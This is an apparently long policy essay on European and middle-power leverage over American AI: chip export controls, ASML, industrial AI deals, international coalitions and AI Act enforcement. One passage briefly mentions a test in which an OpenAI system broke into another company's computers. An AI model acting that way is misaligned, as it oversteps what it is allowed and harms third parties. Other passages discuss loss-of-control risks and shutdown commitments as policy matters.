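Before Europe threatens to withhold anything from the United States, it has to consider how the US could retaliate. The US controls several things that Europe needs, and losing most of them would hurt Europe faster than anything Europe could withhold would hurt the US.

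| American measure | How soon Europeans would feel it |
|---|---|
| Suspending AI models or cloud services | Within hours |
| Stopping intelligence sharing | Within hours or days |
| Raising tariffs | Within weeks |
| Blocking American parts for ASML's machines | Within weeks or months |
| Refusing licences for AI chips | Within months, as expansion stops and old chips wear out |

The most far-reaching legal tool is the foreign direct product rule. Export law normally covers goods that leave a country's territory. This rule lets the US also require a licence for certain goods made abroad, if the manufacturer used American technology or software, or a plant that depends on them. In 2020 the Commerce Department applied it to chips for the Chinese company Huawei, and Taiwan's TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, one of its largest customers. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American equipment,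 so the rule could cover nearly every advanced chip. When the department extended the rule to more chipmaking equipment for China in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan, but it could withdraw that exemption.

Chip licences are a simpler threat. In January 2025 the Biden administration divided the world into three tiers with different limits on AI chips. Some EU members were in the top tier and others in the second. The Trump administration rescinded the scheme in May. Leicht points out in *The Awareness Gap* that the tiers would have endangered joint European projects, yet the affected governments hardly reacted in public. He also suggests why Washington might be stricter with Europe than with China. American officials who favour selling chips to China argue that it would otherwise develop its own. Europe would not have its own chips in five years, so refusing to sell to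 it would not create a competitor.

Washington can also retaliate in areas unrelated to AI. In December 2025, according to Leicht, American negotiators brought food-safety standards into talks with the UK about a technology agreement. Losing access to American intelligence is a much more serious concern. In March 2025 the US suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week to pressure its government. European states that rely on American intelligence to help defend Ukraine would have to expect similar treatment, and Leicht admits that no clever AI policy can solve this problem.

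These measures also harm the US. A cloud company that cuts off European customers may never win them back, and American strategy towards China depends on allied ports, factories and export controls. But the US can usually withstand this harm for longer than its allies can do without its services.

### A threat to hold back chipmaking machines

Suppose Washington again cut Europeans off from the best American models, and the Dutch government responded by refusing export licences for EUV machines until access returned.

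The Netherlands would first have to decide whose ASML deliveries to stop. Nvidia and Anthropic do not buy machines from ASML but rely on processors from TSMC in Taiwan and memory mostly from South Korea. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030* reports that China bought 33% of the machines ASML sold in 2025, mostly older types, and South Korea bought 25%, followed by Taiwan. Memory manufacturers account for most of ASML's revenue, according to Heise's *Lithography systems*. An effective halt would therefore hurt Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC first. The Netherlands would be hurting companies from places it might want in a coalition to influence the United States, which buys few of the machines directly.

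The machines already in factories would keep working, so chip production would not fall immediately. A new machine takes months to install and test, and an advanced wafer then spends about three months in the factory. American AI companies would probably not run short of chips for at least six months, though share prices would react at once. Chipmakers' expansion plans would stop sooner, which would hurt them because demand already exceeds supply.

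TSMC could soften the shortage by using existing machines for AI chips instead of phone chips. ASML's standard EUV machine can process 230 wafers an hour. If it runs at 60% of that speed and each wafer passes through twenty times, one machine can handle about 60,000 finished wafers a year. If each wafer holds 60 large processors, 70% of them are usable, and each AI chip needs two, that is enough for roughly 1.3 million AI chips. These assumptions are rough, and AI chips also require memory, packaging and many other machines. But chipmakers already own well over 200 EUV machines, so they could protect the most profitable AI production for quite a while.

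The Dutch government could cause damage faster by also stopping spare parts and maintenance. Machines, including those that make chips for European phones and cars, would then begin to fail within weeks or months. A government seems unlikely to do this except in a crisis much worse than June's.

A complete halt would immediately cost ASML about €630 million a week, based on its 2025 sales. Some of those sales would only be delayed, since customers would still want the machines later, but customers would also have a new reason to fund competitors.

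The US could respond before its chip supply shrank. ASML builds the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, so an American ban on exporting them would prevent the company from finishing new machines for any customer. The US could also suspend more services, raise tariffs or withhold intelligence. Europe would face these losses within days or weeks, but its own measure would take months to affect American AI companies.

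The threat is therefore not credible in an ordinary commercial dispute. Leicht calls export controls on ASML's machines an "appealing desperation move", even though they might harm Dutch and European interests. The threat would be more believable if Washington had already cut off models, chips and cloud services, because Europe would then have much less left to lose. Threatening to withhold ASML's machines is thus better suited to deterring a complete and lasting cut-off than to regaining access to one model for three weeks.

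China's limits on rare earth exports show that a threat to withhold supplies can work. In April 2025 China responded to American tariffs by requiring export licences for several rare earths and the magnets made from them. Some car factories paused production within weeks, and by the summer Washington had agreed to relax several of its own export restrictions, including those on chip-design software. China could withstand retaliation, had shown that it would act, and had a product that factories used up quickly. The Netherlands has a stronger monopoly, but it could not withstand retaliation and has not shown that it would act.

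A softer version seems more promising. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht describes a deal in which the allies expand production of chipmaking equipment and keep supplying it to the American side, and in return can buy a share of the resulting chips. The implied alternative is that the allies expand production more slowly, which would be less provocative than a ban and easier to sustain. He also mentions threatening to sell some equipment to China. ASML could profit from such a sale, so carrying out the threat would not require it to accept losses. But the threat would alarm Japan and Taiwan, and might persuade Washington that the Europeans had become opponents.

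### Joining European factories to American models

Leicht's essay *Alliance Engine* proposes that Europe try to make itself too useful to cut off, rather than threaten American companies. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra has attacked this idea in two 2026 articles, *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* and *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*.

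Leicht argues that when intelligence is abundant, the ability to build and test physical things becomes scarce. A model might design a better robot arm in an afternoon, but someone would still have to build and test it. In a suitable factory, sensors would record what went wrong and send the results to the model, which would revise the design for another test. Leicht guesses that such a factory could be almost as hard to build as the model. Germany, Japan, South Korea and Italy have far more people with the necessary skills than they have AI researchers. His *Roadmap* makes a similar case, with a longer list of bottlenecks that includes robotics, unusual sources of data and chip equipment.

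He adds that AI multiplies the value of the factories a country already has. Suppose the US has 100 units of industrial capacity and China has 180. If better AI makes American industry 50% more productive and Chinese industry only 20% more, the US reaches 150 and China 216. If allies with another 100 units also use the American models, they and the US together reach 300. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a US government competing with China might want German factories to have the best AI.

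*Alliance Engine* therefore recommends that governments encourage and subsidise joint ventures between their manufacturers and American developers, and relax rules on industrial data. Allies could then "capture a share of AI-driven growth" and gain influence over the American AI industry. Leicht came to this view reluctantly, having called industrial AI "the watchword of the world's most uninspiring AI strategies". He wants governments to negotiate early, because he expects their terms to get worse as AI becomes more important. He also wants them to screen foreign takeovers, because a family that owns a specialised manufacturer might sell it for a few billion to an investor such as Jeff Bezos's company Prometheus without realising how valuable the factory would be once AI improved.

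In October 2026 the German government signed a declaration of intent with Nvidia on AI for industrial machines (Daws, 2026, *Germany and NVIDIA sign industrial AI declaration in Berlin*). Such a declaration commits neither side to much, but it indicates that Berlin has Nvidia in mind as a partner.

Caffarra agrees that Europe's wealth lies in its industrial knowledge and that AI could increase it, but she disagrees about who will keep the profits. In her view, they go to the party with more bargaining power, which depends on what each party could do if the deal ended. A manufacturer can choose among several suppliers before it adopts an American model, but once it has rebuilt its production around one model and one cloud service, leaving would mean rebuilding it again. The supplier can then raise prices or change the terms. A contract might prevent this for a few years, but Caffarra argues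 that no contract survives long once circumstances change.

She also worries about what the supplier would learn. To be useful across a company, a model needs access to designs, customer contracts, prices, margins and correspondence. She doubts that customers could rely on any promise from the supplier to keep this information in Europe.

Her precedent is Europe's experience with digital platforms. European companies built businesses on American search engines and app stores, and expected fair treatment because an app store needs apps. But there were two important app stores and about two million apps, so Apple could manage without almost any particular one. The same may be true of factories. An American developer needs industrial partners, but if a manufacturer in Stuttgart asks for too much, the developer can go to a competitor in Nagoya.

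This is the best point in the dispute, because Leicht shows only that American AI needs factories, not that it needs any one company's factory. Only a very specialised manufacturer, or a group of manufacturers that negotiated together, would have the leverage he describes. He concedes in the 80,000 Hours interview that the US could cut off even a country with sophisticated AI-driven machinery and suffer much less harm than that country would.

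The interview predates Caffarra's articles but contains a partial reply to them. A German company that refuses American models will also have little bargaining power if it loses its customers to foreign rivals that use them. Leicht also expects developers with contracts and equipment in Europe to lobby against restrictions, though this would do more to protect access to the models than to protect the manufacturer's share of the profits.

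Caffarra argues that Europe should build its own infrastructure and that open-weight models are now close enough to American ones that Europe need not depend on the latter. But the second point weakens her claim that integration is a trap. If open models are good enough, a manufacturer can threaten to switch to one, and its American supplier has to offer decent terms. If they are not, rejecting American models is expensive. She could reply that the cost of switching comes from the software and equipment around the model, so even an equally good alternative would not help. That may well be right, but a manufacturer can influence that cost before it signs a contract.

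The disagreement therefore depends largely on how easily a company can switch suppliers. A company can leave within weeks if it keeps its records on its own machines, gives the supplier only the data each task needs, and regularly tests a second model on the same production line. Governments could make these precautions a condition of the subsidies Leicht proposes, and on those terms integration seems worth trying. But a subsidised joint venture tied to one developer's model and cloud would justify most of Caffarra's fears.

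Caffarra also asks who pays for the arguments in favour of integration. Leicht is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment and one of six advisers to Astralis Foundation's call for proposals, which will distribute about $10 million for work on middle powers and AI safety. Neither role shows that American AI companies are behind his views. Caffarra herself campaigns for European technology. She says the argument for integration fails whoever funds it.

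### What changes when governments act together

Joint action helps most with chip equipment and materials. If only the Netherlands restricted exports, Washington could concentrate its retaliation on one small country. If Germany, Japan and South Korea joined, Washington would have to punish several important allies at once. Together, the four could withhold both machines, which would create pressure slowly, and materials, which would create it sooner. They could also share the losses. Compensating ASML for six months without sales would cost at most about €16 billion, which would strain the Dutch budget but be manageable for the EU.

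The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument of 2023 already provides a legal basis for some of this. It allows the EU to restrict exports, services and access to public contracts when another country uses economic pressure to change EU policy. A weighted majority of governments can decide that coercion has taken place, so a single member cannot block the response. Japan and South Korea are outside the instrument and would have to make their own decisions.

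Joint action also helps with data-centre sites, though less dramatically. If Norway, Canada and Spain each offer cheaper power to attract the same developer, most of the benefit goes to the developer. Agreeing on minimum terms, such as requiring developers to guarantee access in return for a grid connection, would stop the countries from bidding against each other. Public authorities would also get better terms by buying AI services together than through thousands of separate contracts. Joint action helps little with talent, because researchers choose their own employers.

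The main obstacle within each country is that companies, not governments, own most of these assets. ASML, Samsung and Tokyo Electron answer to shareholders who want them to sell as much as possible. ASML also owns about 11% of Mistral, but that stake cost €1.3 billion, or 4% of one year's sales, so it has far more to gain from American demand for chips than from a European rival to OpenAI. Siemens and other manufacturers want the best model they can buy. Newman (2026) argues in *The table Carney wants a seat at?* that private firms, rather than states, are writing the rules of the AI era. That is too strong for export licences, which governments can refuse whatever the company wants. It is more accurate for industrial data and research talent, where a government often learns about a deal after it has been signed.

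Even so, governments have good reason to protect the chokepoints they hold, for example by paying for research that keeps a product ahead of its imitators. Winter-Levy and two colleagues at Carnegie find that chokepoints help in almost every scenario, and help most in those where AI poses the greatest threat to middle powers' economic and political standing. A country without a chokepoint would need years to build one, and until then its best source of leverage would be an agreement with countries that have one.

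## Existing coalitions and what they have agreed

No group of middle powers has yet agreed to use its chokepoints together. Since 2023, however, governments have signed many other agreements on AI, covering subjects from model tests to chip supplies. The United States takes part in most of the larger ones and leads one, so few are coalitions of middle powers alone. These agreements are still the best evidence of what middle powers will promise each other.

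### Six purposes and how they conflict

Governments form coalitions on AI for at least six purposes. They may want access to foreign models, as the G7 allies did when they proposed a trusted-partners scheme in June 2026. They may also want to test models together, or to align their rules so that companies do not face different ones in every country. Some coalitions protect supplies of chips and minerals, and others pool money to build computers or models.

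The most ambitious purpose of a coalition is to restrain dangerous AI development. On 21 September 2026, leaders from more than twenty countries signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, asking for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems. France did not sign at the launch, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

| Arrangement | Began | Governments | Main purpose | Money announced |
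|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima Process | May 2023 | The G7 and the EU | Aligning rules | None |
| AI summits | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU at first, 88 signatories in 2026 | Safety at first, later mixed | $400 million for a foundation |
| UK-Canada AI security partnership | May 2024, renewed October 2026 | UK and Canada | Evaluating models | None in the renewal |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | November 2024 | Ten founding members, including the US and the European Commission | Evaluating models | More than $11 million for research |
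| Pax Silica | December 2025 | 24 by June 2026, led by the US | Securing supply chains | $250 million fund, proposed |
| Canada-Germany Sovereign Technology Alliance | February 2026 | Canada and Germany | Building capability | None in the agreement itself |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | November 2026 | Six at first, nine a day later | Evaluating models and aligning rules | None |

None of these arrangements is legally binding, and their purposes can conflict. A state that wants access from an American laboratory has a reason not to press it on safety, and that reason gets stronger as the frontier premium grows. Suppose Canada is negotiating with OpenAI for guaranteed capacity for its hospitals when Canada's AI safety institute finds that OpenAI's newest model helps users write malware. The health ministry will want the institute to delay publishing the finding, even if OpenAI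 never threatens anyone.

Testing institutes have a milder version of the same problem. AISI tested unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers, and a developer that disliked its findings could stop cooperating. Building AI capability can also make a government less willing to restrain it. Once Canada owns part of Cohere, it will have a financial reason to oppose limits on training.

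A government with something to offer can sometimes avoid choosing between early access to models and being heard on safety. Britain gets both because of AISI's technical skill, but most middle powers have no comparable institute.

### Carney's case for issue-by-issue coalitions

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made the best-known argument for choosing different partners for different purposes. In a speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, he said that the old rules-based order was not coming back, because great powers now used tariffs, finance and supply chains to coerce other countries. He argued that the world would be poorer and more fragile if each country tried to supply itself with everything. A middle power that negotiated alone with a great power would have to take what it was offered and compete with its neighbours to be the most accommodating.

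Carney proposed that middle powers share the cost of protecting themselves by forming coalitions "issue by issue" among countries with enough in common to act together. On AI, he wanted like-minded democracies to cooperate so they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning the great powers and the biggest cloud companies. He called the general approach "variable geometry", a term Europeans had long used for arrangements such as the euro, which only some EU members have joined.

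The alternative to variable geometry is a bloc, in which the same members take common positions on many issues. Variable geometry is quicker because a country that objects can stay out instead of holding up the others. It also suits countries that agree on only a few things. India, for example, can join a group on chip supplies without accepting European views on regulation.

But members of a bloc can trade favours across issues. The Netherlands might risk some of ASML's sales to restore France's access to a model if it expected French help on another issue later. Members of a group that deals only with model testing can't make such bargains. Each new group also needs its own negotiations and officials, and a producer state can deal with the groups one at a time.

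Carney's approach works well for testing, where any competent partner is useful and nobody has to make large sacrifices. It works much less well for deterring a cut-off, which requires countries to accept losses for each other's sake. Canada has followed the approach more closely than any other country. It belongs to the G7 process and the testing network, has separate AI partnerships with Germany and the UK, signed the September and November calls, and agreed on an Alliance for the Future with the EU in October 2026.

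### The Hiroshima Process and the AI summits

The G7 began the Hiroshima Process under Japan's presidency in May 2023. That October its members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, with the EU also taking part) agreed on eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI. Under the code, companies should test their models for serious risks before and after release, report what the models can and cannot do, share information about incidents and protect model weights from theft. In May 2024 Japan launched a wider "Friends Group" with 49 countries and regions.

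The main result so far is a reporting scheme run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. Since February 2025 companies have been able to answer a common questionnaire on how they follow the code, and the OECD published the first 20 sets of answers that April. This makes it easier to compare companies' safety practices, but the companies decide what to disclose and the OECD does not check their answers.

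A separate series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The participating countries, including the US and China, acknowledged that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. Britain announced the institute that became AISI, and the participants supported an international scientific report on AI risks, which Yoshua Bengio has chaired.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the most specific promises of the series. Sixteen companies promised to publish how they would judge whether a model's risks were intolerable, and not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep below that level. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government, ten countries and the EU also agreed to coordinate their AI safety research.

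After the Seoul summit, the hosts shifted the focus away from safety. At the Paris summit in February 2025, dozens of governments signed a general statement on open, inclusive and ethical AI. The signatories include Canada, China, Germany, India and Japan (CNW, 2025). The US and the UK refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry, while the British government cited concerns about national security and "global governance", as the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported. The summit also launched Current AI, a foundation for AI in the public interest, with $400 million from governments, companies and charities.

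In New Delhi in February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations, including the US, the UK and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration that dealt mostly with spreading the benefits of AI. The number of signatories had tripled since Bletchley, partly because they had to commit to so little.

### Cooperation between testing institutes

The Seoul statement led to a network of government testing bodies, launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its founding members came from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator. The new name omits "safety", which the Trump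 administration had already removed from the American institute's name.

The network cannot demand a model from a developer or stop a release. Its useful work has been on testing methods. In an exercise published in 2025, members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Farsi, Korean and Swahili, and found that safeguards tended to work somewhat less well outside English. Few institutes could have checked ten languages with their own staff. In a later exercise, members tested AI agents for problems such as leaking private data, which helped them find where their methods gave different results.

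The network is also vulnerable to changes in Washington. In November 2026, Euronews' *Le centre américain de sécurité de l’IA CAISSI sans direction* reported that the American centre had no director and was moving closer to the White House. The other members can test public models without American help, but the most important tests take place before release and require the cooperation of American companies and probably the tolerance of the US government.

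Some pairs of governments have gone further. On 13 October 2026 the UK and Canada renewed a partnership on AI security they started in May 2024. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) sets out plans to develop compatible security standards, share more information, and hold regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and how to evaluate them. The two countries will also look into exchanging staff and running coordinated tests.

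The most distinctive part of the agreement is the plan to send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A network that includes Kenya and the European Commission could hardly share secret findings about hacking that way. The two institutes had already worked together on the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control, which AISI launched in July 2025 with the Canadian AI Safety Institute among its backers. The agreement gave neither institute any new legal power over developers.

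### The Canada-Germany alliance

Canada and Germany have come closest to backing a declaration with money. They announced a Digital Alliance in December 2025. On 14 February 2026, their digital ministers signed a declaration of intent on AI at the Munich Security Conference and launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026), the two countries plan to expand secure computing power, bring research to market and train more specialists to reduce their dependence on foreign technology.

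The declaration also named LawZero as a possible area of cooperation, and the two governments funded it seven months later. Cohere and Aleph Alpha had commercial reasons to merge and might have done so without the alliance, but the LawZero funding clearly resulted from the ministers' plans.

Other countries have been slower to join. On 19 February, Canadian and Norwegian ministers met in New Delhi and committed to exploring Norway's participation, along with cooperation on computing power and safe frontier models. The Government of Canada's short *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* uses some form of "explore" five times. Norway would be a useful member because it has plenty of hydropower and Germany is short of cheap electricity. But the three countries would still need a much larger budget to build anything near the frontier.

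### Pax Silica

In December 2025, the United States launched Pax Silica, an alliance on chip and mineral supplies meant partly to make its members less dependent on China. By early June 2026, Australia, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the UK had joined, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026).

The EU took longer because its governments disagreed. On 27 March their representatives failed to authorise the European Commission to open talks with Washington. Agence Europe's *Semiconductors* reported that France would have voted against. Three days later, Agence Europe's *‘Pax Silica’ and semi-conductors* (2026) reported French officials' response that seven other countries had taken the same position, wanting more clarification and objecting to the American refusal to negotiate.

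France called the pact an attempt to colonise Europe and said it contradicted the EU's plans for technological sovereignty, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*. Sceptics also feared that it would limit the EU's freedom to set its own export controls and screen foreign investment. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands firmly supported the pact and wanted Europe to present a united front to Washington, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*. Greece, Finland and Sweden joined on their own.

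The Commission ended the delay with guarantees about how members would govern the initiative and what role EU governments would have, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. After consulting the US State Department, it also confirmed that the Pax Silica declaration was a political statement without legal force. Ambassadors approved EU entry on 3 June without discussion. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the signature on 25 June, less than two weeks after Washington cut Europeans off from Anthropic's best models. Argentina, Chile, Kazakhstan and others joined in the same week, bringing the total to 24. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), citing the Financial Times, attributes that count to the American official in charge.

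Membership in Pax Silica did not bring better treatment under the June directive, an early test of its value. Japan, India, the UK and several others were already members, and their citizens lost access to Fable 5 like everyone else. Washington broke no promise, because Pax Silica covers supply chains, not access to models. Membership may also make it harder for a government to use a chokepoint it controls. A Dutch government that has publicly committed to secure supply chains among allies would find it more embarrassing to withhold ASML's machines from one of them.

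The disagreement with Europe returned in November, when the US tried to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact. EU governments complained of vague definitions, a clash over the term "superintelligence" and risks to their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). On 15 November the State Department released the San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists its ten signatories as the US, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the UK. The EU, Canada and all EU member states are absent from the list.

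The ten countries agreed to treat protecting critical supply chains as a shared task, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). They were worried that hostile states could gain military and intelligence advantages from their technology, and Jiji Press' *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) interprets the timing as a message to China before a summit between the American and Chinese presidents. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that five working groups will coordinate the details and that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) mentions a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, but questions how either will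 be financed.

The list of signatories may matter more than the text. The UK, Japan, South Korea and India, four of the five countries that an EU-led coalition would most want to attract, signed an American security declaration that European governments had objected to days earlier. Signing does not prevent them from working with the EU on other matters, but it suggests they will not wait for European approval.

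### The Paris Call

Six days before the San Francisco Declaration, President Macron brought together about fifty leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video. They agreed on the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the Élysée published.

The first governments to sign the Paris Call for AI safety and security were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four research and civil-society groups, including LawZero, also supported the Call. It stayed open for endorsements, and by the next morning the list in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also included Japan, Sierra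 Leone and the UK. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, was no longer listed, and the Dutch government gave no explanation.

The signatories made three main commitments. First, they will build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They will focus on the risks from hacking, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from models that escape human control. They will publish test results in a standard format, except for sensitive findings, and set up a public repository of evaluation material.

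Under the second commitment, on responsibility, developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to be able to shut down any model within their control, including during training and internal use. Governments accepted that their laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage in another country.

The third is to share information about serious incidents and agree on how to classify them, so that a warning from one country makes sense in another. Governments also promised confidential channels for employees of AI companies to report serious risks without retaliation.

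Parts of this would help with exposure to accidents. The promise to be able to shut down models during internal use covers tests like the one in which OpenAI's system broke into another company's computers. Clear cross-border liability would also give victims in middle powers a remedy they mostly lack now.

But the commitments give the signatories a lot of discretion. Developers will support outside testing only "where appropriate" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that allows very little testing today could argue that it already complies. All parties will strictly follow the safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which adds little in countries that have none. On incidents, the parties agreed only to consider "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The shutdown promise also has limited value for open-weight models, which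 developers cannot recall.

The Call has no deadline, budget or secretariat. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks it is too weak, and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. The wording also differs slightly between governments, with the French and Dutch versions naming verification as an area where the signatories urgently want results and the Canadian version leaving it out. This difference has no legal effect in a political declaration, though it would be crucial in a treaty on restraining AI.

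The missing signatories are a bigger weakness. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. The published lists also do not include xAI or any Chinese developer. Two of the most important American developers did sign, which is more than the middle powers could have achieved with an agreement among themselves. However, no company can promise how its government will behave, and the Call does not bar signatories from cutting off foreign users.

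Only three of the EU's 27 members were on the list of 10 November. The EU itself, Germany, Italy, South Korea and India were not. Macron organised the Call as president of France, so the list is weak evidence of whether governments would refuse an invitation from Brussels, but it shows that a European initiative on AI safety can go ahead without most of Europe. The UK and Japan signed both the Call and the San Francisco Declaration within a week, which fits Carney's idea of variable geometry.

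### From practice to binding rules

Three years of agreements have produced many declarations and some useful technical work but hardly any enforceable duties. This is partly because the agreements with the broadest membership need the consent of the US, China or both. A leader can also announce a declaration immediately, while a treaty has to pass through parliaments and might force a government to do something it later regrets.

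The main exception is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a 46-member human-rights organisation separate from the EU, calls it the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. Canada and Japan have signed it. It will take effect after five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members, and countries from other regions can then join. The convention mainly concerns how governments use AI, exempts national security and lets each country decide how to deal with private companies, so even in force it would give Canada no say over how OpenAI tests its models.

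Defenders of the softer agreements would reply that binding rules often begin as shared practice. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors founded in 1974, has no legal authority. But its 1988 agreement set the minimum capital that international banks should hold, and more than a hundred countries eventually wrote some version of it into their own rules. Officials who had worked out a common method found it easier to adopt it than to invent another.

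Non-binding agreements on AI have already shaped binding law. The OECD's non-binding definition of an AI system became the model for the one in the EU's AI Act. In Seoul, companies volunteered to publish how they would handle severe risks. Sixteen months later, California's Senate Bill 53 required the largest frontier developers to publish such a framework. Legislators could require this partly because leading companies were already doing it and could hardly argue that it was impossible.

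This is a good argument for the testing network and for a common way of classifying incidents. It is weaker for middle powers than the Basel example suggests, because the Basel Committee's members supervised the world's largest banks and could impose the agreed standards on them at home, while Canada and Japan do not supervise OpenAI. California could turn a voluntary practice into law because most of the developers are based there. Other governments would have to make compliance a condition of selling in their markets, or persuade someone with more power over the developers to adopt the standard. The Paris signatories could take the much smaller first step of publishing their own test results in the format they promised, which requires nobody's permission.

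## Whether the EU can lead through its AI rules

The Paris signatories promised to develop common safety tests. The EU had already gone further, making tests a legal condition of selling the most capable models in its market. The case for EU leadership rests mainly on this law and has four premises:

1. The EU has binding rules for the companies that build the most capable models.
2. Those companies will not give up the European market to avoid the rules.
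3. The EU can enforce the rules and is willing to do so.
4. Other middle powers can adopt the rules, or benefit from them without adopting them.

The first three would be enough to protect Europeans, but leading a coalition also requires the fourth. Companies might follow EU rules everywhere because that is simpler, in which case Canadians would benefit even if their government did nothing. Or other governments might copy the rules into their own law.

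### What the AI Act asks of model developers

The AI Act has two levels of duties for GPAI models. The basic level applies to models that took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, images or video, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Their developers must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

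The second level is for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in models above 10^25 operations, although a developer can try to show that its model is an exception. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Testing must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names the main risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, hacking, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

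Publishing a model's weights does not exempt a developer from this second level. Mistral's Large 4 probably falls under it, so the Commission can fairly deny that it wrote the rules only for American companies.

The Act does not specify much about how much testing is enough. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Developers that sign its safety chapter write down how they will judge and limit severe risks, and report to the Commission's AI Office on each model. The Code is one of two instruments in Schwab and colleagues' sample that call for "human uplift" testing, which measures what a model adds to what its user could already do. For example, testers might compare how far novices get in planning to grow a dangerous virus with the model versus with only a search engine.

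Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, Elon Musk's company has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta has not signed (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta still has to obey the Act. Under Article 55, developers that do not follow the Code or a European standard must show the Commission that they comply in some other adequate way.

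The Code has limited legal force even for companies that sign it. Schwab and colleagues point out that only official European standards give a company a presumption of compliance, and none yet exists for GPAI models. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments to the Act, also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity. The EU's most detailed safety rules therefore bind only the companies that accept them. If Google withdrew, the Act's broad duties would still apply to it, but Google and the Commission would have to argue about what those duties meant.

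The Code's reporting requirement for near misses is also weak. A developer has to tell the AI Office about a near miss only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the near miss materially undermines its case that the model's risks are acceptable. The developer makes that judgment itself, although it also knows the most about the problem.

### Enforcement powers and fines

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access to models, require developers to reduce risks, fine them, and ask them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It still prefers to begin with detailed private talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, and to use its formal powers if these fail.

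Under the fining rule on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to turnovers above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A developer with a turnover of €200 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover, because 3% would be only €6 million.

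The Commission can fine a company for intentionally or negligently breaking the rules, or for refusing access to a model or giving misleading answers. It must first share its preliminary findings and hear the company. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

A fine of 3% of a company's annual worldwide sales equals about eleven days of sales. If proper testing would delay a new model by two months, a company in a close race might prefer to risk the fine. The company would find it harder to ignore a request to withdraw the model from Europe, because refusal can lead to another fine.

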